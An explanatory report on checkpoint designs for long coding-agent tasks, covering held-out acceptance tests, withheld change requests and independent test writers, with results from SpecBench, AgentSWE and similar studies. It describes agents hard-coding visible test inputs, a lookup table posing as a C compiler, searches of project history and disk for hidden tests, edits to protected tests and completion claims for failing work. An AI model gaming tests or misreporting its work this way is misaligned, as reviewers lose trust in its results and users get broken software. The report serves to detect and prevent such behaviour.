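# Checkpoint designs that resist deferred or faked work

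## What a checkpoint checks, and how unfinished work gets past it

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, write code and run programs. People now give these agents tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and they often divide such tasks into milestones, which are parts that the builder delivers and a reviewer accepts separately. The builder is the agent, person or team whose work is under review. The reviewer may be a person, a second agent or a script that runs tests. Each milestone ends with a checkpoint, a review in which the reviewer either lets the work continue or sends it back.

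On long tasks the reviewer cannot read everything. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes a product at OpenAI in which agents wrote every line of code. In five months the code grew to about a million lines through roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed changes that enter the product one at a time), with three engineers at first and seven later. Human review was optional, and people's capacity to check quality became the bottleneck. Other small teams now face large volumes of code too. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) describes a university course whose first assignment required pairs of students to build an application of at least 100,000 lines. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes a company that took over an agent-built system of about 241,000 lines in a single delivery. Reading that once at 400 lines an hour would take a reviewer about 600 hours. Many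 of the system's defects surfaced only under production load and real data.

So the reviewer relies on a few signals that are quick to check. If every test passes, the program gave the expected output for the inputs someone tested. A report shows what the builder claims, and a demo shows that one path through the product worked once. All of these are imperfect substitutes for the work itself. The Decoder reported in March 2026 on a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, in which four experienced open-source developers reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the automated tests, often because the code did not fix the underlying problem. METR's *Research Update* (2025) gave a rougher estimate that contributions passing all the human-written tests needed 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the time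 the original maintainer had taken for the whole job. Both figures are for models older than today's.

An engineer at Anthropic describes a builder agent that worked in sprints, one feature at a time. Before each sprint, it agreed with a separate evaluator agent on what "done" would mean. For one sprint on a level editor, they agreed on 27 criteria. After each sprint, the evaluator clicked through the running application and failed the sprint if any score fell below its threshold. When a stronger model came out, the engineer dropped the sprints and kept a single evaluation at the end, because the model could now keep a long build coherent without them. How finely to divide a task therefore depends on the builder and can change when a new model comes out.

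### A service in ten milestones

For example, suppose an agent builds a document-sharing service in ten milestones. The first requires that only the owner can read a document and that a deleted document is never returned. Later milestones, which add features such as sharing and search, all depend on the first.

Suppose the builder has three visible tests, meaning tests it can read or run while it works. In the first, Alice asks for her own document and gets it. In the second, Bob asks for Alice's document and is refused. In the third, Alice deletes the document, asks for it again and gets nothing. The requirement covers every user, every document and every route by which a document can leave the service, including lists, download links and stored copies. Because the tests check only three requests, the builder can pass them with much of the work unfinished.

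### Deferred work and faked work

Deferred work is required work that the builder leaves for later while presenting the milestone as done. Faked work is output that makes a check pass without providing the function the check stands for. The same piece of code can be both, and both terms apply regardless of the builder's motive.

If a builder openly reports a gap, such as that deletion hides a document from direct requests but not yet from download links, the work is just as incomplete as if the gap were hidden, but the reviewer can decide what to do about it. Such admissions look trustworthy. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build and extend other agents from written requirements, then compared the builders' final reports with the records of what they had done. The records contradicted some claims of completion but no admission of partial failure.

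An ordinary bug is work that the builder did and got wrong. For example, the service might compare deletion times across two time zones, so that a document stays readable for an hour after its owner deletes it. A test may fail in the same way for a bug as for a missing feature, and users suffer the same harm. But while a bug and a faked pass both need a fix, a faked pass also gives the reviewer reason to doubt the same builder's other passing results.

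A checkpoint that tests parts separately will miss failures that appear only when the parts run together, even if nobody has postponed or faked any work. For example, the deletion code might mark a document as "archived" while the reading code looks for the word "deleted", and each passes its own tests. Such mismatches are common when a change spans several codebases. *CrossSWE* (Sun, 2026) tested five models on 171 such changes. The best model solved 58.48% of them, and inconsistency between repositories was the most frequent kind of failure, at 44.2%.

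### Four hard cases

Suppose the delete function is a stub, a placeholder with the right name and no working body, that just returns "success". The builder has marked it TODO and reported that deletion does not work yet, so it is a declared gap. But if a test checks only that the delete request returns "success", the stub passes, and by the letter of the definition that pass is faked even though the builder has been candid. The declaration helps only if it reaches the person or system that decides whether to accept the work. A human reviewer who reads the report will discount the pass, but an automatic gate that checks only the test results will let the work through.

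The same stub is deferred work if it is left out of the report and the milestone is called complete. The TODO comment is still a marker, a visible sign of unfinished work that a text search can find, but a reviewer won't learn about the stub from one comment somewhere in 100,000 lines. In the final evaluation at Anthropic, a music program had a similar problem. Its record button switched on and off but captured no sound.

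Now suppose the service refuses Bob because the code contains the instruction "if the user is Bob, refuse", while Carol can read everything. The most obvious kind of faked work is a function that returns the expected answer only for the test inputs. Eleven of the builds that Wang and colleagues commissioned scored at least 90 out of 100 on the cases the builder could see but averaged 9.9 on cases it could not. One of the eleven had hard-coded its two visible cases. The benchmark SpecBench also studies the gap between scores on visible and hidden cases.

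Most fitting to the test is less blatant than that. Two builders in the same study sorted incoming tasks by keyword and sent each to a recipe written for the visible categories. One gained 59.4 points on the visible cases this way but lost 15.1 on the others. A workable way to distinguish such fitting from legitimate work is to change a detail of the input that the requirement treats as irrelevant, such as Bob's name. If the work no longer passes, the original pass depended on the test. A list of fixed answers can be legitimate, since a function that turns country codes into country names should contain one.

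The finished module that nothing calls is the hardest case to classify. The builder has written a correct permission checker that passes its own tests, but the code that answers requests never uses it, so any user can read any document. Although the checker is real work, the milestone also required connecting it, and presenting the milestone as done makes this deferred work. It is also faked work if the reviewer took the module's passing tests as evidence that the service protects documents, regardless of the builder's intent.

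Wang and colleagues examined 33 deliveries in which a builder added features to an existing product, and found that 28 left some feature absent, never invoked or only partly carried out. One delivery passed every basic validity check but left four of its five required kinds of output empty in every held-out case. Reading the code is a weak way to catch such gaps. For agents built from scratch, Wang and colleagues also had a model grade the source code without running it. Excluding the weakest builder, deliveries that scored zero in use got 44.2 for their code, and those that scored above zero got 45.8.

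### Why passing becomes the target

Passing tests are informative because finished work usually passes and unfinished work usually doesn't. That link weakens once acceptance depends on the tests. This is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) applies the law to coding agents. Tests, grading rubrics and automated judges only approximate what somebody wants, so optimising against them also rewards work that scores well without being what that person wanted.

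A little arithmetic shows the size of the effect. Let *p* be the share of milestones that arrive finished and *g* the probability that an unfinished one passes the checkpoint, and assume that finished work always passes. The share of passing milestones that are really finished is then

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) · *g*).

When *p* is one half and *g* is 0.1, 91% of the work that passes is finished. If *g* rises to 0.6, that figure drops to 62.5%. The tests and the amount of finished work are the same, but more of the unfinished work passes.

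Training is one thing that raises *g*. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times, and the procedure strengthens whatever came before a pass, whether that was a repair or a copied answer. The Qwen Team examined attempts by one of its own models, which passed the tests on 60% of its training tasks. The model retrieved a ready-made solution in 4.3% of attempts, and those attempts passed 72% of the time, so training on the results would favour retrieval. It overfitted to visible tests in 30% of attempts, which passed only 52% of the time. Harder tasks may well provoke more overfitting, which would explain some of the lower pass rate, but the figures suggest that a shortcut can be common without making a pass more likely.

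Unfinished work can get past a checkpoint without any intent to deceive. A wrong solution may pass because the tests are thin and nobody noticed. Deferral can have even more ordinary causes. The engineer at Anthropic found that some models start wrapping up early when they approach what they treat as the limit of the text they can keep in view. A human contractor with a deadline and a list of acceptance tests will also tend to work down the list. The builder's intent mostly doesn't matter to the reviewer, because the same check exposes the missing function either way.

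### How often it happens

Two studies from November 2026 give some idea of the scale, though they measure different things. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) looked at attempts to find an answer instead of working it out. Nine models each tried 20 difficult repair tasks from three large open-source projects, three times per task. Gui had cut off the network and removed later versions of the code from the project history, so there was no answer to find. Nearly every model searched for one anyway. Some looked in the project's history for a later fix, some in the raw storage underneath that history, and some across the whole disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. Models searched on 18 of the 20 tasks, and the other two were among the easier ones.

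Claude Opus 4.8, the baseline, was near zero. Its only flagged action was inspecting installed packages on a task about a broken build, which Gui regards as ordinary engineering. The study did not include OpenAI's GPT models. Gui calls the behaviour a shortcut learned in training environments that leaked the answer. That is plausible, but the experiment observed only the finished models, not their training. It also counted attempts rather than faked deliveries, since the agents could read the code but not edit it, and it used tasks selected for difficulty. The results show that the inclination is common on hard tasks, but they don't measure how often it occurs in everyday work.

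*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) puts an agent into a simulated software company with 26 colleagues who hold parts of the requirements, and grades the result with private tests. It has 101 assignments, each in a different real codebase. The reference solutions average nearly 3,000 lines, according to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026). The two best of eleven models passed about 63% of the tests for new behaviour but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Missing information was only part of the problem, because when two models received all the requirements at the start, they passed about 16 percentage points more tests but completed no more assignments.

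An assignment counts as complete only if every test passes, so a single overlooked requirement makes it fail, and the 8% completion rate does not mean that the other 92% were faked. A more relevant figure for a checkpoint is the share of requirements that were reported as done but failed their tests, which Cornelißen puts at 255 of 826 (31%) for Claude Opus 5.5. That figure includes deferred work, faked work and plain bugs, though some details suggest which kind of failure occurred. In 49 runs the agent stopped with assigned work still open. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait for an answer, it never asked again. In 15 of the 94 assignments that prohibited changes to existing tests, agents altered or deleted test code.

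Newer models may finish more of their work. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested 18 models on simulated nine-hour days in a company, where a model passed a day only if it met every obligation and did nothing prohibited. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 69.6% of the days, and 13 of the models passed fewer than 20%. The tasks were office work, so the results are only indirect evidence about code.

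A team that wants a harder checkpoint can choose among several techniques, from hidden tests to random audits, and should ask the same three questions about each. Would it catch failures like the permission checker that nothing calls, or the refusal that works only for Bob? What is the least work that would pass it? How much reviewer time and computing does it need, and how often does it reject correct work?

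## Held-out acceptance tests

A held-out acceptance test checks whether the builder's work meets a milestone's specification, using a case the builder cannot read or run before submitting it. After the builder submits the work, the reviewer freezes that version, and the hidden tests run somewhere the builder cannot access. Their result decides whether the milestone passes.

In the document-sharing service, the three visible tests involve Alice, Bob and a single deletion. A held-out suite for the same milestone might have Carol request Alice's document, or have Alice delete a document and then list everything she owns. The milestone's written requirement covers both cases. The refusal that works only for Bob fails when Carol makes her request, and the stub that returns "success" without deleting anything fails when the document still appears in Alice's list. The permission checker that is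 never called fails when any unauthorized user sends a request to the running service.

If the reviewer adds these cases to the visible suite instead, the builder can run them, read Carol's name and write a second exception for her. A larger visible suite makes such exceptions more tedious to write, and at some point doing the job properly is less work. But the reviewer no longer has any cases that the builder hasn't seen.

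A held-out test also has to stay within the specification. If a hidden test checks that Alice can restore a deleted document within 30 days, but nobody mentioned restoring documents, honest builders will fail it too. Most overreach is smaller. For example, a hidden test might expect the service to answer Bob with "not found" when the builder chose "forbidden". Both answers refuse him, so unless the specification names one, the expected answer is only the test author's preference and the rejection is a false alarm.

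Researchers encountered the underlying problem before coding agents existed, in automatic program repair, where software searches for a patch that makes failing tests pass. Some patches passed the tests without fixing the fault. *Automatic Programming* (2024) attributes this partly to the tests, since a list of inputs and expected outputs is always an incomplete specification.

### What a gap is supposed to show

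Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, built a benchmark around the visible/held-out gap, which is the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on held-out tests. They call it the "reward hacking gap", after the usual name for scoring well on a measure without achieving what it stands for. Their argument has four steps:

1. The held-out tests require nothing beyond the specification.
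2. An honest solution therefore passes both suites.
3. The builder cannot fit its work to tests it cannot see.
4. So a gap shows that the builder fitted the work to the visible tests.

Whether hidden tests stay within the specification depends on who writes them and how carefully. Zhao and colleagues state in each specification that people will use the finished system in complex, end-to-end ways, which makes it fair to test several specified features together. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) were stricter. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, two language models, and then two people from outside the project, checked that every hidden test traced back to a requirement in the written instruction.

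The second step is weaker than it looks because hidden tests often reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of that coding benchmark, covering problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* attributes those faults to the tasks' origin in real software projects, which leaves them too strict, too vague or misleading as exercises. Tests written directly from a specification should have fewer of these faults. As a safeguard, SpecBench also includes a reference implementation for every task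 that passes both test suites. This proves that at least one solution exists, though a different honest solution could still fail.

The third step works only if the agent can't access the tests. Some of the agents in Gui's experiment searched for the hidden tests, and The Decoder reports that some models copied SWE-Bench Pro solutions from the projects' histories. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, ran their grader in a separate container that received only the code the agent had committed. Using public test suites can expose the tests in a less obvious way. In SpecBench's C compiler task, 150 of the 299 held-out tests come from a published suite for the GCC compiler, which may well have been in a model's training data. Reporting results back to the builder also makes a hidden suite less effective over time.

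Even if the first three steps hold, a gap may arise because the held-out tests are harder. Suppose an implementation handles each feature correctly in 90% of situations, and the builder fixes every failure in the visible tests until 100% of them pass. If the remaining faults are independent, a hidden test that needs three features at once passes about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The gap is then 27 points, even though the builder did only ordinary debugging.

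### Thirty systems built from scratch

SpecBench has 30 systems-programming tasks, with reference implementations ranging from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating-system kernel. The builder gets a written specification, starter code made of stubs, and on average 59 visible tests. Another 93 tests, on average, are held out. Each visible test exercises one feature. For a SQL database, the visible tests select rows, join tables and group results separately, while the held-out tests combine these operations in a single query.

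Zhao and colleagues tested Codex running GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode running models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot and MiniMax. An outer program told each agent which version of its code to work on next, following one of three strategies:

- Linear refines a single version step by step and delivers the last one.
- Autoresearch does the same but keeps the version with the best visible score.
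- AIDE grows a tree of versions, picks the most promising one at each step, and drafts, debugs or improves from there.

In about 2,000 runs, visible scores were close to the maximum almost regardless of model or strategy, while held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code's visible scores exceeded its held-out scores by roughly 43 to 48 points under all three strategies. Codex had its largest gap with Autoresearch and OpenCode had its largest with AIDE, so no strategy was reliably safer. Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps, but even the strongest had a gap. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by MMLU, an older general-knowledge exam that measures coding ability only crudely.

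Longer search did not reliably close the gap either, and some of the largest gaps grew. The same group had earlier studied agents that speed up small programs for graphics processors. The visible measure was the speed of the program alone, and the hidden measure was the speed of a full training job that used it. The gap between success rates on the two rose from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

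The main result is that the gap grows with code size. The increase for every tenfold rise in code is given as 28 percentage points in the abstract but 27 in the body, which specifies that the figure is for the 90th percentile, the level that only one run in ten exceeds. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines. The fit has an R-squared of 0.21, so size leaves most of the variation unexplained and is a poor predictor of the gap on any single task.

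SpecBench's large tasks average 54 visible tests and its small ones 53, although the large tasks' reference implementations are about nine times as long. Visible tests per thousand lines therefore fall from about ten to just over one, and this thinner testing could explain part of the apparent effect of task size. Reviewers will usually encounter large tasks and thin testing together, since few teams write ten times as many acceptance tests for a milestone ten times as large.

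The models in these experiments are now several releases old, but Cuadron and Gupta tested newer ones with a slightly different design. They gave ten agents chains of 20 requests drawn from the histories of 140 real Python projects and ran hidden tests after every request. The agents could see no official tests for the new behaviour, so they wrote their own and submitted when satisfied. On their first attempts at the chains, Claude Opus 5.5 passed the hidden tests on 84.0% of requests and GPT-6 Astra on 75.2%. Current models thus still submit a good deal of work that passes their own checks but fails hidden tests.

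### Three cases, and one discarded program

| Program | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table posing as a C compiler | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Real compiler from the same run, discarded | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| SQL database with isolated handlers | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

Codex used the lookup table to fake nearly all the work of a C compiler, which translates programs written in C into instructions a machine can run. It ran the visible test programs through the GCC compiler already installed on the machine and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" computes a fingerprint of the program it receives, looks up the matching output and produces code that prints it. It produces nothing useful for programs that aren't in the table.

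Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, but AIDE passed it over because the table had a better visible score. A team that assigns a milestone to several agents and keeps the delivery that passes the most visible tests is selecting in the same way, and it can end up with a fake even if most of the agents did honest work.

Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* (2026) describes a similar program from AgentSWE, a study by Wang and colleagues in which coding agents built other agents. One coding agent was asked to build an agent that analyses databases. It wrote a 2,073-line program that recognised phrases from its two visible examples and ran queries prepared for them. The program scored up to 99 out of 100 during development but failed all six hidden cases. In five, it stopped almost at once because it didn't recognise the request,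 and in the other it looked for a table that did not exist.

The SQL database involved no such trick. The agents often wrote separate code for each feature, and each piece worked alone. But the pieces shared no record of which columns exist, which table they come from or what other names a query has given them. When a query joined employees to their departments and then grouped the result by a department column, the grouping code could not find that column. The program passed every visible test and about a third of the held-out ones. This task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about 9 points and the 65-point gap is rough.

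Claude's C Compiler differs from the others because its builder never worked with SpecBench. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 186,000 lines under what Zhao and colleagues describe as continuous human supervision, checking the work against GCC's "torture" suite of more than 900 C programs, all of which the compiler passes. In SpecBench it did well on valid programs, correctly handling more than 97% of those that combine features. Nearly all its failures came from accepting programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two.

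The torture suite contains only valid programs, which explains the blind spot. The score also overstates the compiler's performance, because half of SpecBench's held-out tests for this task come from that suite. If the compiler passes all 150 of those, as one would expect, it passes about 99 of the other 149, or 66%, and the gap is more than twice the published one. It must also have accepted roughly four-fifths of the 61 invalid programs.

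This case casts doubt on the first step of the argument. Rejecting invalid programs is part of a compiler's job, so the error tests are reasonable. But Zhao and colleagues present the held-out tests as combinations of features that the visible tests already cover, and the visible tests for this task cover only features of valid programs. A builder that failed the error tests might have fitted its work to the visible suite or read the specification too narrowly. In a real milestone, stating that the compiler must report invalid programs would prevent this ambiguity.

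### Which number should decide

A program that does nothing fails both suites, so its gap is zero. In the compiler task, AIDE's runs had gaps from 0 to 99, with a median of 55, and the gaps of 0 came from programs that didn't work at all. The held-out pass rate, rather than the gap, should therefore decide whether to accept a milestone. The gap is useful afterwards, because a low held-out score with a perfect visible score calls for a different investigation than low scores on both.

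The number of held-out tests also matters. A shortcut that works in a share *s* of the situations the specification covers will pass *k* hidden tests, drawn independently from those situations, with probability *s* to the power *k*. If it works 90% of the time, it has a 53% chance of passing 6 tests, a 31% chance of passing 11, and about a 0.5% chance of passing 50. Real tests overlap, so the real chance of passing is higher. A small hidden suite still catches a lookup table that fails on every new input, but nearly complete work can easily pass.

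Small differences between the suites deserve little weight. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found that most runs did at least slightly worse on held-out data, including runs that a judging model labelled honest. The runs it labelled as reward hacking had a much larger median gap. The judge could see the held-out scores, so this difference mainly shows that its labels were consistent with the gaps. The findings still suggest that reviewers should expect some gap from honest work and investigate large ones.

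### Is it cheating or poor integration?

The main objection to the "reward hacking gap" is that it mostly measures how hard it is to build a coherent large system. This objection comes from SpecBench's own findings. When Zhao and colleagues inspected and sorted the programs, deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, the features failed to work together or the program mishandled unusual inputs. An agent that isn't skilled enough to integrate a database will show a gap even if it never tries to game anything.

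The objection is right about what the gap measures. The hidden tests are both unseen and harder than the visible ones, so the design cannot separate the two effects. A cleaner design draws both sets at random from the same pool, so that they are equally hard on average. Wang and colleagues came close to this, drawing visible and held-out cases from one pool in five tasks where a builder had to improve a working agent's score on an existing benchmark. The chosen versions gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and only 1.8 on the held-out ones, and the builders' records showed fitting to visible cases in 14 of the 25 runs.

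Greater difficulty can hardly explain that difference, so the difference is the best evidence in these studies that fitting occurs. Some of it may still be luck, because the procedure delivered whichever version had scored highest on the visible cases, and the best of several noisy scores is usually too high. Either way, the customer loses most of the promised improvement on new cases.

A checkpoint should catch poor integration even when nobody meant to cheat. The specification requires a database that answers queries, and a database whose features work only separately does not meet it, so its passing checks count as faked work. Held-out tests may not be the best tool for catching deliberate cheating. Zhao and colleagues note that on the EvilGenie benchmark, a language model judge detected reward hacking better than held-out tests did.

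Letting such failures through also makes later requests more likely to fail. Cuadron and Gupta found that a request built on code with an undetected mistake failed about twice as often as one built on sound code. The agents rarely went back, and repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed. An outside check recovered part of the loss. When the experimenters told the agent after each failed request only that verification had failed, and allowed one repair, the share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%. But the share of chains with a broken test along the way also rose, by 3 to 9 percentage points. Repairs worked more often when the message named the failing test, but naming it reveals that test to the agent.

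The cause does matter afterwards, because a fake like the lookup table casts doubt on the builder's other milestones, while an integration fault only needs fixing. Either can produce a large gap, so when one appears, someone should read the code or the record of how the agent produced it.

### Showing the builder more tests

If the hidden tests check for something the builder should have known, an obvious remedy is to show the builder more tests. Zhao and colleagues tried this while keeping the hidden tests unchanged. Some builders saw only the usual single-feature tests. Others also saw tests that combine features, and a third group saw combinations about as difficult as those in the hidden tests.

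When the builder could see combinations, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. (The 65-point gap above is for one inspected program.) Zhao and colleagues think more tests help when an agent has the skill to do the work but lacks feedback. They suggest the agent struggled with the compiler because the larger test suite imposed conflicting requirements on tightly connected code.

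Changes in the gap are hard to interpret because the gap can also shrink when a builder starts failing the new, harder visible tests. With only 11 hidden tests, the 26-point improvement on the SQL database amounts to passing about three more of them, if the visible score stayed level. The experiment still shows that extra visible tests can't be relied on to replace hidden ones.

Builders need some visible examples. Wang and colleagues varied the number of examples on two tasks, with three builds at each setting. On a task that translates scientific PDFs, the average held-out score was 0 without examples, 34.3 with two and 33.2 with four. On a task that produces slide presentations, the averages were 4.2, 33.5 and 15.2. Scores vary a great deal between builds, so three builds are too few to conclude that the extra examples did harm. But the jump from none to two is large on both tasks. Examples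 show details that the written requirement leaves vague, such as the exact form of the output. Without them, a builder may fail only because it guessed those details wrong.

The sensible arrangement is to keep a visible test suite that shows what the task requires, including a few combinations of features, and to hold back other cases for deciding whether to accept the work.

### The withheld change request

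A project with several milestones can also use its own future requirements as hidden tests. In a withheld change request, the reviewer reveals the next milestone's requirements only after the builder hands in the current one, then uses them to test whether anyone can build on the delivered work.

Suppose the second milestone of the document service lets Alice share a document with Carol. The reviewer gives this request to a fresh agent that has the delivered code but no memory of how it was written, then runs the tests for sharing and all the tests for the first milestone. If the access rule is just an exception for Bob, the fresh agent has no general rule to extend. If nothing calls the permission checker, the agent may add sharing to it and pass the checker's own tests, but Dave can still open the document even though Alice never shared it with him.

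The reviewer wants to know if a competent builder can add sharing without breaking what already works. Sharing is a new requirement, so this is not strictly a held-out test, and nobody should reject the first milestone for lacking sharing.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to 36 problems with 196 checkpoints in total. At each checkpoint the agent receives a new specification and its own earlier code, but no test suite and no record of previous conversations. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for text. The next checkpoint adds two more languages, later ones add searches by code structure and automatic fixes, and the last adds three more languages. An agent that wrote Python-specific logic throughout the first version has a lot to rewrite. *SWE-CI* (2026) also uses successive changes, so that the effects of early decisions show up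 in later rounds.

In the original experiments, no agent completed any problem without failing a test. The best agent, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of checkpoints under the strict rule, which requires passing every test for the current and all earlier checkpoints. It passed the core tests, which cover behaviour that the specification states or shows, at 66.8% of checkpoints. The best scores from newer models are only slightly higher. On Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra has the highest strict score, at 16.33%. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest core score, at 73.98%, and a strict score of 14.29%.

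Those low scores don't by themselves show that the earlier code was hard to extend. The strict rule carries every old failure forward, and the hidden tests include edge cases that the agent has to infer because the specification doesn't state them. A fair acceptance test should avoid such cases. Code quality did decline as the work went on. In 77% of the sequences, complexity became more concentrated in functions that were already complicated, and one program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. But nobody can tell how many of the later failures the decline caused without a comparison in which the same agent extends better code.

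Pan and colleagues made that comparison, though on smaller changes. They took 100 sequences of three changes from 50 real Python projects. Agents attempted each later change twice, starting once from the developers' earlier code and once from their own. Across 1,996 pairs of attempts, agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. When all the earlier tests also had to pass, the difference was 14.0 points.

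Nearly all of the difference came from faults already in the agent's own code. In 68% of the pairs, that code was failing earlier hidden tests before the new task began, and only 1.9% of those attempts ended with all tests passing. In one project, the agent's first change split input into lines incorrectly. The agent reused that logic in the next task and failed, although it solved the same task when starting from the developers' code. Where the agent's code passed the earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. When tasks that the earlier changes had already solved were excluded, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to +6.1.

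Cuadron and Gupta found similar results over longer chains of requests. When hidden tests had verified the earlier work, agents succeeded about as often on agent-written code as on human code, with a difference of no more than 4 percentage points for any model in that comparison. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, completed 95.9% of next requests on its own verified code and 96.5% on the developers' code. Its success rate fell to 78.1% when three or more earlier requests in the chain had failed.

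A withheld change request therefore seems mostly to expose faults that good held-out tests would have found a milestone earlier. It may reveal more when an agent designs a whole system from scratch, as in SlopCodeBench. The developers' changes in Pan and colleagues' study had a median length of 17 lines and were made to projects whose structure people had already settled, so bad architecture could do little damage. The effort needed for the next change isn't a good substitute measure either. When agents succeeded from both starting points, they used only about 3% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) when starting from their own code.

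Failing a milestone because its design didn't anticipate the next request would usually be unfair, since the builder often couldn't have prepared for it. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 147 groups of later requirements in 61 tasks. Only 42 followed a direction that the earlier requests supported, and the earlier information determined the exact behaviour in just 16 of those. Another 85 depended on something the user had not yet said or discovered.

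Withholding requirements doesn't necessarily make the work worse. Feng and colleagues had 12 models attempt every task both with the full specification at the start and with requirements arriving in stages. The models completed 40.3% of tasks with the full specification and 51.6% with staged requirements, even without reports of what had failed. Staging gives an agent more sessions and lets it concentrate on one thing at a time, which probably accounts for some of the improvement. In a staged version that also reported failures, 11.4% of the requirements that had been met failed a later check.

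Given these results, a checkpoint should run the held-out tests for the current milestone before the change request, because a change built on an existing fault will probably fail however good the design is. If the milestone passes, the reviewer can release the next requirements and rerun the old held-out tests after the change.

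## Writing held-out tests and keeping them useful

When an agent delivers a milestone every few hours, another agent usually has to write the held-out tests. Those tests add little if their writer makes the same mistakes as the builder. Independence of the test writer can mean three things:

- **Separate context:** the writer has not seen the builder's code, tests, notes or conversation.
- **Separate model:** the writer is a different language model, preferably from another company.
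- **Separate incentive:** the writer gains nothing when the builder passes.

In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) adapt similar distinctions from an IEEE standard for critical software. They add that the builder's process should not start, configure or stop the test writer. Otherwise, a builder could keep requesting new test suites until it got an easy one.

### When code and tests are wrong together

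A test consists of an input and an oracle, which is whatever decides if the output is correct. A builder that misreads the specification will write its oracles from the same misreading. Suppose it takes "a deleted document is never returned" to mean that the document disappears from lists, while old download links keep working. Its code keeps the links working, and its test checks that they do. The test then passes on code that violates the requirement, even though the builder was trying to do the job.

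In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) showed a language model a faulty version of a text-comparison function from a widely used Java library and asked it to write tests. The function treated text objects of two different types as unequal even when they contained the same letters. The model wrote a test that required this incorrect result.

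In a repeat of the exercise, 11 models wrote tests for 318 Java methods, each with a buggy and a repaired version. When the models saw the buggy code, 3.84% of their tests asserted the buggy behavior, compared with 0.46% when they saw the repaired code. Only 2.98% of the tests written from buggy code exposed the bug, compared with 8.51% of those written from repaired code. The models that wrote the most bug-finding tests from repaired code also tended to write the most bug-asserting tests from buggy code, so using a more capable test writer doesn't solve the problem.

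Models wrote bug-finding tests for more methods when they couldn't see the code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen had each model first describe what a method was supposed to do, then write tests from that description alone. The average number of methods with at least one bug-finding test rose from 45 to 73. It rose only to 52 when the model saw the code along with the description.

A builder that writes its tests in the same session can also see its own code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty solutions that five models had written for short Python tasks, leaving out the faults that were easiest to catch. Tests that a model wrote in the same conversation, after the faulty code, caught about 14% of the faults. Tests written in a fresh conversation from the task description caught 25%. Asking a model that could see the code to reason step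 by step, or to question its own tests, did not close the gap.

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests when it had the code and questioned its own work, but those tests caught fewer faults, so the number of tests doesn't explain the difference. In many cases, tests written from the description triggered the faulty behaviour less often than the others but detected it more often. Most likely, the tests written with the code in view reached the fault but expected the wrong answer.

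### Does the test writer need to be a different model?

Two models with separate contexts can still misread a specification in the same way, as people do. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write a missile-launch program from the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated that experiment with agents from several vendors, running 48 programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The main cause was a shared mistake in geometry. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many computed the circle that passes through all three. When the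 points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that covers them. A test writer that made the same mistake would mark the wrong answer as correct.

Using different models reduces the overlap in failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of five programs that voted on each answer. Groups that mixed models achieved 44% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% for groups from a single model. The benefit may shrink as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. But the stronger models in the 2026 study had more distinctive failures, so the trend for code is unclear.

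There is less evidence about incentives. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to other models. The finding is about ratings, not tests, but it is another reason not to show the builder's conversation to whoever checks the work.

### A trial on three small services

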